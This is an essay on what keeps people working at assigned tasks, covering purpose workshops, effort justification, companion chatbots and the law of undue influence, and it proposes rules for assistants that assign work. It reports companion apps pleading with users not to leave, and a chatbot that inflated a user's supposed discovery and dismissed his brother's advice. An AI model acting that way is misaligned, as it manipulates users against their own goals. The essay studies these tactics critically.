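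Such surveys can't establish that giving people a purpose makes them stay. A good manager might make the work feel meaningful and also be the reason people want to stay. Someone who has already decided to leave may start to see the job as pointless. Intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. *The Effects of a Short-Term Corporate Social Impact Activity on Employee Turnover* (Portocarrero and Burbano, 2024) compared what new bank employees said about staying with who left, and found a correlation of only −0.19.

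Records of who leaves are better evidence. Bode, Singh and Rogan (2015) compared employees who joined their company's social initiative with similar colleagues who didn't, and concluded that taking part explained at least some of the difference in how long they stayed. But people who already plan to stay may be more willing to volunteer, and matching them with similar colleagues can't fully correct for that.

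Portocarrero and Burbano avoided this problem by choosing participants at random. They studied 221 recent recruits at a large Latin American bank, which invited 158 of them to an extra day of induction without saying what it involved. Those who came went to a secondary school for poor students, where each spent 90 minutes helping one student think about life after graduation. Ten months later, 20.9% of the invited recruits had left the bank, compared with 34.9% of the 63 who had spent the day at work as usual.

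The share of people who left was 40% lower in the invited group. Portocarrero and Burbano describe this group as about 50% less likely to leave, but that figure is the reduction in the odds of leaving. With so few people, the true difference in the share who left could be anything from about 1 to 27 percentage points.

The recruits seem to have stayed partly because the day at a school made them think the bank treated people fairly, though such a day is weak evidence of how a bank treats its staff. The online workers who asked for less money from a charitable employer responded in a similar way. The bank had picked this single good deed, which had little to do with banking, and it apparently kept some recruits in their jobs for most of a year.

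### The "Meaning at Work" experiment

*Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025) studied almost the opposite approach, in which a company asked its employees what their own purpose was. The company, a consumer goods multinational with about 124,000 staff, had been running a workshop called "Discover Your Purpose" since 2017. The researchers randomly invited half of 2,967 entry-level office employees (2,976 according to the abstract) in 14 countries, including India, Mexico, Nigeria and Italy. About two-thirds of those invited took part. Those not invited had to wait until the study was over.

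Participants spent two weeks on readings and exercises based on the ideas of Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who thought the search for meaning is people's main motive. They then met for a day in small groups and told four stories from their lives: what they had loved as children, a challenge that had shaped them, something they enjoyed outside work, and a success. The group helped each person find a common theme and complete the sentence "My purpose is to...". The company's head of human resources had settled on "to be a firework artist", which he connected to coordinating many creative people. Finally, participants asked themselves whether they could pursue their purpose in their current job.

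The researchers tracked everyone for two years.

| | Control group | Effect of an invitation | Effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the company in a year | 13.2% | +2.8 points | +5.1 points |
| Performed below standard | 10.4% | −2.6 points | −5.3 points |
| Performed well above standard | 12.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Received a bonus | 75.8% | +3.4 points | +6.7 points |

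Reflecting on their purpose therefore led some people to leave. The difference in departures appeared within three months of the invitation and had not closed after 16 months, so these people were probably not just leaving earlier than they had planned. Performance improved because weak performers either left or got better. Ashraf and colleagues attribute half of the improvement to each, but the part due to departures is not statistically significant, so the even split is only a rough estimate.

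The company could easily have misjudged the workshop's effect from its own records. Among employees outside the experiment, those who chose to attend were 7 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than those who didn't. The workshop actually made leaving more likely, but the records hid this because it attracted people who were going to stay anyway. Surveys that find that people with a strong sense of purpose are loyal could be misleading for the same reason.

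### One's own purpose and the employer's

Ashraf and colleagues explain the departures with a simple model. Each job has a fixed salary *S* and a certain amount of meaning *m* for a given person. The person has an ability *θ*, and *λ* measures how clearly they see the meaning in whatever they do. Meaning makes effort less costly, so people work harder at a meaningful job and earn a larger bonus. When the person chooses the best level of effort, and the employer sets the bonus rate that maximises profit, the job is worth:

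*S + θ²(1 + λm) / 8*

The person stays only if their current job pays enough extra salary to make up for any meaning they could find elsewhere:

*Extra salary ≥ (λθ² / 8) × (meaning of the other job − meaning of the current job)*

In an invented example, *θ²*/8 is 1,000. The current job pays 3,000 a year more than another job but has 2 fewer units of meaning.

| | *λ* | Gap in meaning | Extra salary needed to stay | Decision at 3,000 extra |
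|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any intervention | 1 | 2 | 2,000 | Stay |
| After discovering a purpose | 2 | 2 | 4,000 | Leave |
| After the employer promotes its mission | 1 | 0.5 | 500 | Stay |

The workshop raises *λ*, so people become more sensitive to the meaning of every job, including jobs at other companies. Those who already have the more meaningful job become more attached to it, and those who don't may leave. An employer who promotes the company's mission raises only the meaning of the current job, which gives nobody a new reason to leave. The third row extends the model to a case that Ashraf and colleagues did not test, and a proper comparison would need to test both approaches in the same company.

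A chatbot can help people discover their own purpose or tell them what it is. If it asks someone who wants to write a novel what they care about and helps them judge whether the novel serves that, they may become more committed or they may drop the book. Anyone who helps people in this way should expect some of them to quit. If the chatbot instead tells the aspiring novelist that they were born to write this novel, it gives them only reasons to continue.

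Employees invited to the workshop also reported that their identity overlapped more with the company's and that work-life balance mattered less to them, which could worry a sceptic. Virginia Minni, one of the researchers, thinks they had stopped seeing work and life as competing, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance* (2026). An employer might also find it easier to get such people to work late. However, invited men were more likely to take parental leave, which is evidence against the idea that the company had simply taken over their lives. Fewer than half of the employees answered the survey.

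The company also promised that it would not exploit what people disclosed or cut the pay of those who became keener. Minni thinks the results could reverse if staff "start feeling like manipulated widgets". The company gained financially. The researchers estimate that each participant produced about $2,016 more a year and earned about $546 more, though the increase in total pay was not statistically significant.

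### Suffering for something and then liking it

The effort people have already put into a project can make it harder to stop. *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) tested this on 63 female students who had signed up for discussions about the psychology of sex. One third joined the group immediately. Another third had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading five mild words, such as "virgin", aloud to the male experimenter. The last third had to read him 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels.

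Every student then listened to the same recording, which they believed was a live discussion. Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could: three people mumbled and contradicted themselves about sexual behaviour in animals. The students rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. Those who had passed the severe test gave an average total of 195, compared with 171 after the mild test and 167 with no test. The mild test made no clear difference, so a little inconvenience does not seem to be enough to raise the ratings.

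Aronson and Mills attributed the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. A student who thinks "I humiliated myself to get in" and "this is a waste of time" can ease the discomfort by deciding that the discussion was interesting. Psychologists call this effort justification. It could affect anyone who has told their family, their colleagues and a few professors about a discovery that a chatbot helped them make.

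Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson repeated the experiment in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), using electric shocks instead of obscene words. People who received stronger shocks to join liked the group more. Shocks that had nothing to do with joining did not have this effect, which counts against the explanation that any discussion seems pleasant after a bad experience.

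Both experiments are old and small, and later research has challenged the theory behind them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports a test by 39 laboratories in 19 countries with nearly 4,900 participants. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, details the test's procedure, which differed from that of the earlier experiments. Students wrote essays in favour of a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. The researchers reminded some of them that they were free to refuse and simply told others to write.

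In the replication, students moved towards the position in their essay by about one point on a nine-point scale, whether or not they were given a choice about writing it. The difference between the two groups was close to zero. Under the usual version of the theory, only people who feel they had a choice should need to justify what they wrote. Students who wrote about a neutral topic changed less. So people's opinions do follow their actions, but psychologists are less sure why. The replication did not test initiations, but if its result carries over to work, people may come to believe in a task by doing it, even when somebody else assigned it.

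### The IKEA effect

People also overvalue things they have made. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely asked some people to assemble a plain IKEA storage box and others to inspect an identical one already assembled. The builders then bid an average of 78 cents to keep the box, and the others bid 48 cents. In another experiment, people folded origami animals, valued their own clumsy attempts almost as highly as those of experts, and expected others to agree.

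Later experiments have mostly found the same effect, including one in which five- and six-year-olds valued toys they had made themselves. The evidence for it is therefore stronger than the evidence for effort justification. But the effect has an important limit, since people whom Norton and colleagues stopped before they had finished their box bid much less for it than people who completed one.

A novel takes months to finish, which should weaken the writer's attachment to it, but a chatbot can divide the work into scenes and congratulate the writer on finishing each one. Most writers do something similar for themselves, and there is nothing wrong with being fond of one's own book. The fondness becomes a problem when a writer quits a job because they expect readers to love the book as much as they do.

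### Doubling down

Escalating commitment means putting more into something because it is going badly and you are responsible for it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive who funds research at one of a company's two divisions. Some students picked the division themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had picked it. All of them then saw how the chosen division had done since and split another $20 million between the two.

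Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division around $9 million. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues supports the finding that people commit more when they feel responsible for the original decision, though the strength of the effect varies a lot between studies.

Continuing a project that has already taken a lot of work can be the right choice. Suppose the novelist has spent 300 hours on the book, and finishing it is worth up to 80 more hours to them. They should stop if it needs another 150 hours, but finish it if it needs another 50, even though they would never have started a project they knew would take 350. The 300 hours can't be recovered, so they matter only because they have reduced the work that remains.

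The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of the remaining work. In Staw's experiment, the students could at least see that sales and profits had fallen. Someone on a mission may rely on the chatbot for both the estimate and progress reports, as Allan Brooks did, and the chatbot can present every setback as another task.

### What communes asked of their members

Groups can hold people in the same way. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. The nine that lasted at least 25 years were more likely than the rest to have required sacrifices, such as celibacy or giving up alcohol. They were also more likely to have made members hand over property, which people might not get back if they left.

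Shared labour was also more common in the communes that lasted. Members worked without wages and often did big jobs like the harvest together. Kanter thought this created a strong sense of belonging. It also made leaving harder, because a member who left lost their friends, home, occupation and daily routine at once.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since a commune whose members were already devoted could ask more of them. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler re-examined the question in 2003 with data on 83 communes. Religious communes that required more sacrifices survived longer, but the number of sacrifices made no clear difference among secular ones. Sacrifice alone therefore doesn't seem to bind people, and it may need a shared belief that makes it worthwhile.

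A mission of world importance could serve as such a belief, and the users in the best-documented cases made sacrifices for theirs. But most of them worked alone with a chatbot, without the other members who made a commune hard to leave. The forums where people exchange awakened personas come closer to what Kanter described, because their users belong to a group with a cause and a common task.

### Machines that ask for care

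People may also keep going because they think somebody needs them. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, spent many years watching children play with toys such as the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that "dies" if its owner neglects it. In *Alone Together* (2011), she argues that looking after a machine makes people attached to it. Children who fed and cleaned a Tamagotchi came to see it as alive enough to deserve the attention.

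Turkle describes an informal test, proposed by the researcher Freedom Baird, in which people hold a Barbie doll, a live gerbil and a Furby upside down. The Furby is a furry talking toy that whimpers that it is scared. People will hold the doll until their arm gets tired, but the gerbil for hardly any time. They hold the Furby for longer than the gerbil and less time than the doll, though they know it is a toy. Turkle relies on observation and interviews, which can suggest how this attachment forms but can't measure how strong it is.

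Evidence about adults comes from users of Replika, a companion chatbot launched in 2017. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 in which users discussed Replika and mental health. Scientific American reports that many users said Replika helped with an existing condition or made them feel less alone, and some preferred it to their friends because it listened without judging.

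Some users had also become dependent on Replika. Laestadius and colleagues found that this differed from dependence on other technology because users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to. Some kept coming back partly for the chatbot's sake, as did people who later felt obliged to keep an awakened persona alive.

In Deci and Ryan's terms, this is introjection, since the user acts to avoid guilt. The study can't show how common it is, because people who post about their mental health on a forum are not typical users. The posts also date from before ChatGPT. Newer chatbots are more convincing, so they might produce a stronger sense of duty, but companies can train them not to present themselves as needy.

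Monti et al. (2026) argue on moral grounds, partly from their own experience with Replika, that it dehumanises users by inviting or demanding emotional attention that it cannot return. This seems too sweeping as an objection to one-sided care, because people are often better for tending gardens and family graves, which give no attention back. Unlike a garden, however, Replika can plead with the user to stay.

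### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied such pleas in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They held 200 short conversations on each of six popular companion apps, said goodbye after about four messages, and classified the reply. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies contained emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%.

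The most common tactics were suggesting that the user was leaving too soon and implying that the chatbot would suffer without them. Others were hinting at something the user would miss, ignoring the goodbye, and describing physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, designed for mental wellbeing, used none of these tactics in 200 conversations, so companion apps don't have to use them. The other apps' replies came after so few messages that they can't have been a response to a long relationship with the user.

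De Freitas and colleagues then ran four experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with an AI companion that the researchers controlled, and it answered their goodbye either neutrally or with one of the tactics. The most effective tactic led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after their goodbye as a neutral reply did. The ratio is this large mainly because people who received a neutral reply wrote hardly anything more.

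People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. But in the last experiment, people who saw manipulative replies were more inclined to abandon the app and complain about it, especially if the reply was clingy or coercive. A hint about something interesting provoked less resentment, so a company that cares only about engagement would probably choose that tactic.

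These experiments measured effects over minutes in people who barely knew the chatbot, so they can't show whether such replies keep anyone attached for months. A shared project would give a chatbot better material for this kind of reply. If the novelist says goodnight and the chatbot answers that it has just worked out how to fix chapter nine, the reply works like the hint about something interesting, but it sounds like help. It may actually be help if the idea is good and the chatbot would readily leave it until morning.

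### When the companion disappears

Some users stop because a company takes their companion away. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of such changes on several platforms, describes earlier research by Jaime Banks, who collected accounts from 58 users of the companion app Soulmate around the time it shut down. Users could experience the shutdown as the end of a relationship. In August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

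*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analyses how people in five Reddit communities for users of AI companions discussed losing a companion. Their reactions depended on what they thought had changed, whether they considered the loss final, who they thought had caused it, and how human they thought the companion was. Many distinguished the companion from the system that ran it. This could make it harder to stop, because a user who thinks the companion still exists somewhere has a reason to keep trying to bring it back.

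People who deleted the app without much distress are unlikely to appear in these discussions, so the discussions probably make the average loss look worse than it is. The study also found that no major platform had designed a way to end such a relationship. It proposes endings meant to help users grieve and direct them towards other people, but does not test whether they work.

Advance notice seems to help. *Disrupted Companionship* cites research in which people who were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended felt less loss than those whose conversation stopped suddenly, with the greatest difference among the most attached. The Rohingya refugees, whose job lasted a fixed eight weeks, also came to no measurable harm when it ended. A paid job with neighbours is very different from a companion chatbot, but an assistant could still agree an end date with its user at the start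 of a project, before effort or guilt makes it hard to stop.

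## How to tell guidance from undue influence

Effort, guilt and affection can keep people in a project they would otherwise leave, but they also keep people in good marriages and worthwhile careers. How strongly someone feels bound to a task therefore doesn't show whether anyone has influenced them improperly. English judges have worked on a closely related problem in cases about gifts and contracts for more than two centuries.

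### The law of undue influence

Undue influence is a doctrine of equity, the part of English law that grew out of appeals to conscience. The leading modern decision is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), on eight cases in which wives had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls said that influence is undue when it would be unfair to treat the resulting consent as an expression of the person's free will, and he thought it impossible to be more precise.

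A claimant can prove actual undue influence by showing improper pressure, such as threats. To raise a presumption of undue influence, the claimant need not show that anybody threatened or even asked for anything. They need to show two things:

- Trust: they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that party had gained ascendancy over them.
- A transaction that calls for explanation: ordinary motives such as friendship or charity do not account for it.

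If a claimant shows that they placed trust in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the other party has to produce evidence that the claimant acted freely. Without the second requirement, every birthday present from a child to a parent would be suspect. The greater the disadvantage to the claimant, the better the explanation has to be. Proof that the claimant took outside advice may not be enough, because people can fully understand a gift and still make it under someone else's influence.

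Californian judges have paid more attention to how the persuasion happened. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), decided by the California Court of Appeal, a teacher had resigned the day after police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, which a court later dismissed. He had gone 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and principal came to his flat. By his account, they said that they wanted to help, that there was no time to see a lawyer, and that the district would fire him and publicise the case unless he resigned immediately.

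The court let his claim go ahead. It described undue influence as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment" and listed seven common signs: an unusual time, an unusual place, a demand to finish at once, heavy emphasis on the dangers of delay, several persuaders against one person, no outside advisers, and claims that there is no time to consult one. The same news would probably have been acceptable if the superintendent had delivered it in his office and given the teacher a night to think.

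California later put a broader test into a law that protects older and dependent adults. The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, requires courts to consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result, though an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. Vulnerability includes isolation and emotional distress, and the tactics include affection, haste and claims of expertise.

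### How far the law fits work

In two English cases, people gave years of work as well as property, and in both the court examined only the property. In *Allcard v Skinner*, Allen (2022) describes a woman who joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1870 and accepted its rules of poverty and obedience. She was, in her own words, "infatuated with the life and with the work". She gave the sisterhood large sums and railway stock, left in 1879, and sued six years later.

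The Court of Appeal found that the sisterhood could not disprove undue influence, partly because its rules stopped her from seeking outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. She still lost, because she had waited too long to sue. Nobody asked the court to decide whether she had freely given the sisterhood nine years of her life.

The other case is the High Court of Justice's *Evans & Ors v Lloyd & Anor* (2013). Wynne Evans went to live and work on a Welsh farm at 14. His wages stopped when he turned 65, but he kept working much as before and had his meals, a home and a state pension. After his death, relatives challenged his gift of two smallholdings to the farming family. The judge upheld the gift because Evans had a mind of his own, the gift was his idea, and his love for people who had become his family explained it. The relatives made no claim about the unpaid work.

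Courts usually remedy undue influence by cancelling the transaction, which can return property such as railway stock but not time spent working. Work also consists of many small decisions that need no explanation individually. A thousand hours on a chatbot's project may be as large a gift as a house, but the user never decides to give them all at once. Judges also usually look for someone who has gained at the giver's expense. Allan Brooks gave his supposed discovery three weeks and much of his peace of mind, but most of that benefited no one, and OpenAI's only visible gain was a subscription.

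Other parts of the law fit chatbots better. Whether someone placed enough trust in another party depends on the facts, not the type of relationship, so the reasoning could extend to trust in a chatbot. However, these cases all concerned people, and a claimant would have to sue a company. Undue influence also doesn't require bad intentions. Allen describes an Australian case, *Hartigan*, in which a follower of Hare Krishna gave a religious community her family home, worth $87,000. The community had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood its teaching on giving, but the court still found undue influence. By this reasoning, a company could not defend itself just by showing that its chatbot meant no harm.

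The seven signs from California would flag only some missions. Brooks's chatbot showed some of the signs when it stressed the danger of delay and dismissed his brother's advice. But an assistant that cheerfully brings up a project every day for a year, at times the user chooses, would show hardly any of them.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have tried to explain what makes influence manipulative even when no property changes hands. On one account, manipulation has to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) includes the nudging of workers by algorithms among its troubling cases. The texts that Uber's male managers sent under a woman's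 name fit the definition well.

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks that people can manipulate others openly. He says manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see what reasons they have. An advertiser who tells a vivid story only because it sells is manipulating the audience, while a teacher who tells it to make a point clearer is not. This account applies easily to AI, since a system trained only to keep people engaged will use whatever keeps them engaged, including good reasons when those work. But the account may be too broad. It could also count someone as manipulative for distracting a frightened friend with a joke, because the joke doesn't offer the friend any reasons.

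Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, also philosophers, agree that people can be manipulated openly, because they often can't resist a weakness they know they have. But they doubt that targeted advertising gravely wrongs most people who see it, since it seldom changes any one person's mind. They worry more about what they call stochastic manipulation, in which a small chance of swaying each person adds up to considerable power over a population.

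Benn and Lazar were writing about advertising and news feeds, but their argument also applies to work. If a platform's message makes each of 100,000 drivers 2 percentage points more likely to take one more trip tonight, no driver loses much, but the platform gets about 2,000 extra trips without raising pay. Only the platform knows how well the message works. Benn and Lazar argue that individual consent can't make this kind of power legitimate and that societies have to decide together how to control it. They admit that whoever controlled it would also hold a worrying amount of power.

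The three accounts disagree about messages whose purpose the company discloses. For example, an app might tell a driver who is logging off, "We send this because it keeps people driving. You are 10 short of 330." By Susser and colleagues' definition, this is not manipulation if the driver reads and understands the first sentence. For Klenk it still is, because the company uses the round number for its effect, and being close to 330 is no reason to drive. Benn and Lazar would not excuse the message for being open, but they would care more about the platform's power over all its drivers, which disclosure doesn't reduce, than about this one driver.

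Klenk seems to be right about the message, since admitting the trick doesn't make 330 a reason to keep driving. But a driver who reads the admission and keeps driving anyway has less to complain about than one who was fooled. Secrecy therefore makes manipulation worse, even if manipulation can exist without it.

### Four questions

Someone who wants to judge a particular case can combine these ideas into four questions.

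- Whose goal is it? Ideally, it is one that the person chose or would choose on reflection. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, calls an AI system adversarial if it behaves as if maximising something that depends on users acting against their considered goals. A video recommender that does well only when people watch more than they think they should is an example.
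- Who gains? If the work mainly benefits somebody else, and neither pay nor affection explains it, it calls for explanation just as a very large gift does.
- Are the stakes stated truthfully? Leaving out an important fact can mislead people as much as a false statement.
- What does refusal cost? The cost may be money, future work, guilt or the loss of a companion.

The questions about truth and refusal matter most, because people who know the facts and can refuse without losing much can usually drop a goal that isn't theirs or turn down a bad deal. If one side gains more than the other, that is a reason to look more closely, but it proves little by itself.

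| | Whose goal? | Who gains? | Stakes stated truthfully? | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver near a bonus | The platform's target, the driver's income | Both | Partly: the bonus is real, but the odds and expenses are missing | The bonus |
| Employee in a purpose workshop | The employee's | Both | Yes | Low, if attendance is voluntary |
| User told of a world-changing discovery | The chatbot's, though it feels like the user's | The company, a little | No | Letting down the world |
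| Unemployed person who asks for a daily plan | The user's | Mainly the user | Yes, if the plan makes no grand claims | Nothing at first |

A bonus is ordinarily a fair offer to a driver, and losing it is not a penalty. The difficulty is that the platform knows things the driver doesn't. In the earlier example of a 20-trip bonus, a driver who is tired after eight trips but carries on ends up 12 better off than if they had stopped, provided they finish, and 36 worse off if demand dries up after the seventeenth trip. If those are the only two outcomes, carrying on is worthwhile only when the chance of finishing is above 75%.

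The platform can estimate this chance from its data, while the driver has to guess. If the platform expects a quiet night and still urges the driver on, it is exploiting the driver's ignorance, even if the message is true. This is a realistic worry. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How Uber uses psychological tricks to push its drivers’ buttons* reports that Uber's techniques sometimes prodded drivers to work at times and places that paid them less.

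**The employee.** The "Discover Your Purpose" workshop does well on all four questions. Its questions were about employees' own purpose, and the departures that followed suggest that it did more than bind them to their employer. Its weak point is that an employer's invitation is hard to decline if managers notice who stays away. Also, someone who has told a group of colleagues about the hardest time of their life can't take it back.

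**The discovery.** For a user in Brooks's position, the answer to each of these questions is bad. The false claim about the stakes also makes it harder to refuse. The user often takes the next step unprompted, but that is a weak defence since, as the High Court noted in *Evans*, a proposal can come from the weaker party precisely because of their trust or dependence. This is undue influence in the ordinary sense, whether or not a court would give the user a remedy.

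An unemployed person who asks an assistant to plan their day is vulnerable, but refusing to help for that reason would be unkind and rather insulting. At first, the plan serves the person's own goal, and they can ignore it without consequences.

The important question is how the arrangement changes. In the first week, the plan might contain two job applications, a walk and a phone call to the user's sister. By the third month, the call might be gone, and the assistant might have added two hours a day on a project that it and the user discuss. The judges in the sisterhood case disagreed about a similar problem. The trial judge gave most weight to the woman's free choice when she joined, while the Court of Appeal looked at her situation when she made each gift. The Court of Appeal's approach is better here too, because the user agreed only to the plan as it stood in the first week.

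### Objections

One objection is that all teaching and management shapes people, so a test that counted every influence on people's values as undue would rule out education. Good teachers change what their students care about, and students can't fully judge the reasons in advance, because learning to judge them is the point of the course.

The four questions have to allow for some exceptions. School is compulsory, so pupils can't easily refuse it, but most people think this is justified because the pupils benefit and the teachers answer to somebody. It also helps to check whether the influence leaves people better able to criticise it. A mathematics teacher gives students the means to catch the teacher's mistakes, whereas Brooks's chatbot gave him code he couldn't read and then used the results as proof.

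Management is harder to defend on this ground, because managers often just need something done. But employees usually know that, and the *Odorizzi* court saw nothing wrong with expecting both sides to look after their own interests when they negotiate the end of a job. It also held that employment does not by itself create a relationship of special trust. People are less likely to be wary of an assistant they see as a friend or an impartial adviser than of a boss.

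The second objection is that adults may choose to serve another's purpose. Nuns, soldiers and campaign volunteers all do, and an outsider who calls them victims is usually being arrogant. Lord Justice Bowen said in the sisterhood case that people under the most complete influence of religious feeling are perfectly free to act on it, and no less free for being enthusiasts. This makes *Hartigan* troubling, because the recipients had warned the woman, and it is fair to ask what else they could have done short of refusing the house.

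This objection succeeds when people know what they are serving. Someone who runs errands for an AI persona as shared fiction, or who has considered the evidence and thinks AI systems may deserve rights, is entitled to spend their time that way. The objection fails when the choice rests on a false belief that the influencer supplied. Choosing a cause also doesn't mean agreeing in advance to every later demand, as the zookeepers' case showed.

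The third objection is that a person may endorse the result afterwards, and nobody else is better placed to judge. For example, a reluctant piano pupil may be grateful as an adult. But influence can produce the endorsement as well as the behaviour. People tend to like what they have suffered for. Users in Sharma and colleagues' study also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

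Regret is unreliable too. The *Odorizzi* court gave the example of a woman who buys a dress on impulse and regrets it after her best friend sees it. The shop has not wronged her, however hard the saleswoman tried to sell it. Approval and regret are both more informative when people know how the other party influenced them, have spent some time away from that party, and no longer depend on it. Brooks rejected his mission once he knew the facts. A novelist who takes a month off, learns that the chatbot praises nearly everyone's chapters, and still wants to finish the book has given good evidence that the project is their own.

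### What is different about an AI system

Most of the ways an AI system could exert undue influence are ones people have always used on one another, such as flattery, false urgency, guilt and claims of special destiny. The four questions work the same way whoever is asking for the work, but four differences make it easier for an AI system to exert undue influence.

A charismatic leader can talk privately with perhaps a few dozen people a week, while one AI model talks with millions. If the model has even a slight tendency to exaggerate the importance of people's projects, it affects many of them at once.

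An AI system can know a lot about each person. A human confidant may know just as much, but seldom remembers every conversation or has data on which approaches worked with thousands of similar people.

A chatbot's constant availability matters because human persuaders usually have to stop when they go home. The superintendent in *Odorizzi* needed a signature that day, since the teacher might have changed his mind after a night's sleep. A chatbot can return to the subject whenever the user opens the app, even late at night when friends who might disagree are asleep.

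The last difference is the company behind the system. Crook argues that people recognise an agent by cues such as a body and self-started movement. In his view, many AI systems pursue goals effectively without showing these cues, so people don't think to protect themselves. His main example is the recommender system. Chatbots pose a slightly different problem, because users feel they are talking to someone, but one who appears to have no interests beyond helping them. The company's interest in subscriptions or the time users spend chatting never comes up.

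The cases about wives and banks offer a model for this. The husband did the persuading and the bank benefited, yet the law makes the bank take steps to ensure that the wife understands the risk. If it doesn't, and her husband did unduly influence her, she can cancel her agreement with the bank. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) confirmed that this duty is automatic, so a bank can't skip it because a particular couple looks safe. The duty applies whenever the bank can see that a loan to a couple will pay off more than a trivial amount of one partner's own debts, in that case £39,500 out of £384,000. These rules cover household borrowing and don't directly apply to chatbots. But if a bank has to guard against the influence of a husband it doesn't control, it seems modest to expect a company to guard against the influence of its own product.

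Some differences favour the user. A chatbot can't sack anyone or turn up at their flat, and people can usually close the app without facing it the next day. Chatbot conversations also leave a written record. The judge in *Evans* had to rely on a solicitor who no longer remembered what he had said 16 years earlier, whereas Steven Adler could read every message Brooks and his chatbot exchanged.

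## Rules for an assistant that assigns work

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their AI models should treat people, and several governments now regulate companion chatbots. These documents and regulations cover manipulation and dependence in some detail, but offer little guidance for a model that assigns work to people. Most of the rules proposed below are meant to provide that guidance.

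### What the companies have written down

Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though the company warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

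OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. It ranks its instructions by authority. Users and developers can change many of them, but nobody can override the "root" rules. OpenAI rewrote it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), contains a "red line" against using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found that the new version left the red lines unchanged and was similar overall.

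| | Claude's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives | Warn users about a bad decision, then let them make it |
| Dependence | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance (2025 version) |
| Engagement | Be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is | Pursue no revenue goal for OpenAI (2025 version) |
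| Manipulation | Change minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument | Red line against manipulation |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update on what sort of relationship a chatbot may have with a teenager.

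The new Spec's most important passage for assigned work is about how far GPT should look beyond what a user asks for. Mowshowitz quotes its warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may point out things the user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. So if someone out of work mentions that they used to enjoy writing, the model could ask whether they would like to write a novel, but it should not schedule the first chapter before they have decided to write one.

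Neither document appears to have rules for a model that assigns work to people, such as a limit on how much of their time it may ask for or a requirement to explain what a task is for. The constitution's test for dependence is whether the user would endorse it on reflection. This could help, but a user might endorse each evening's task and still not endorse the 300 hours they add up to. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

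A company's written rules also differ from its model's behavior. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

### Manipulation and companion chatbots in law

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

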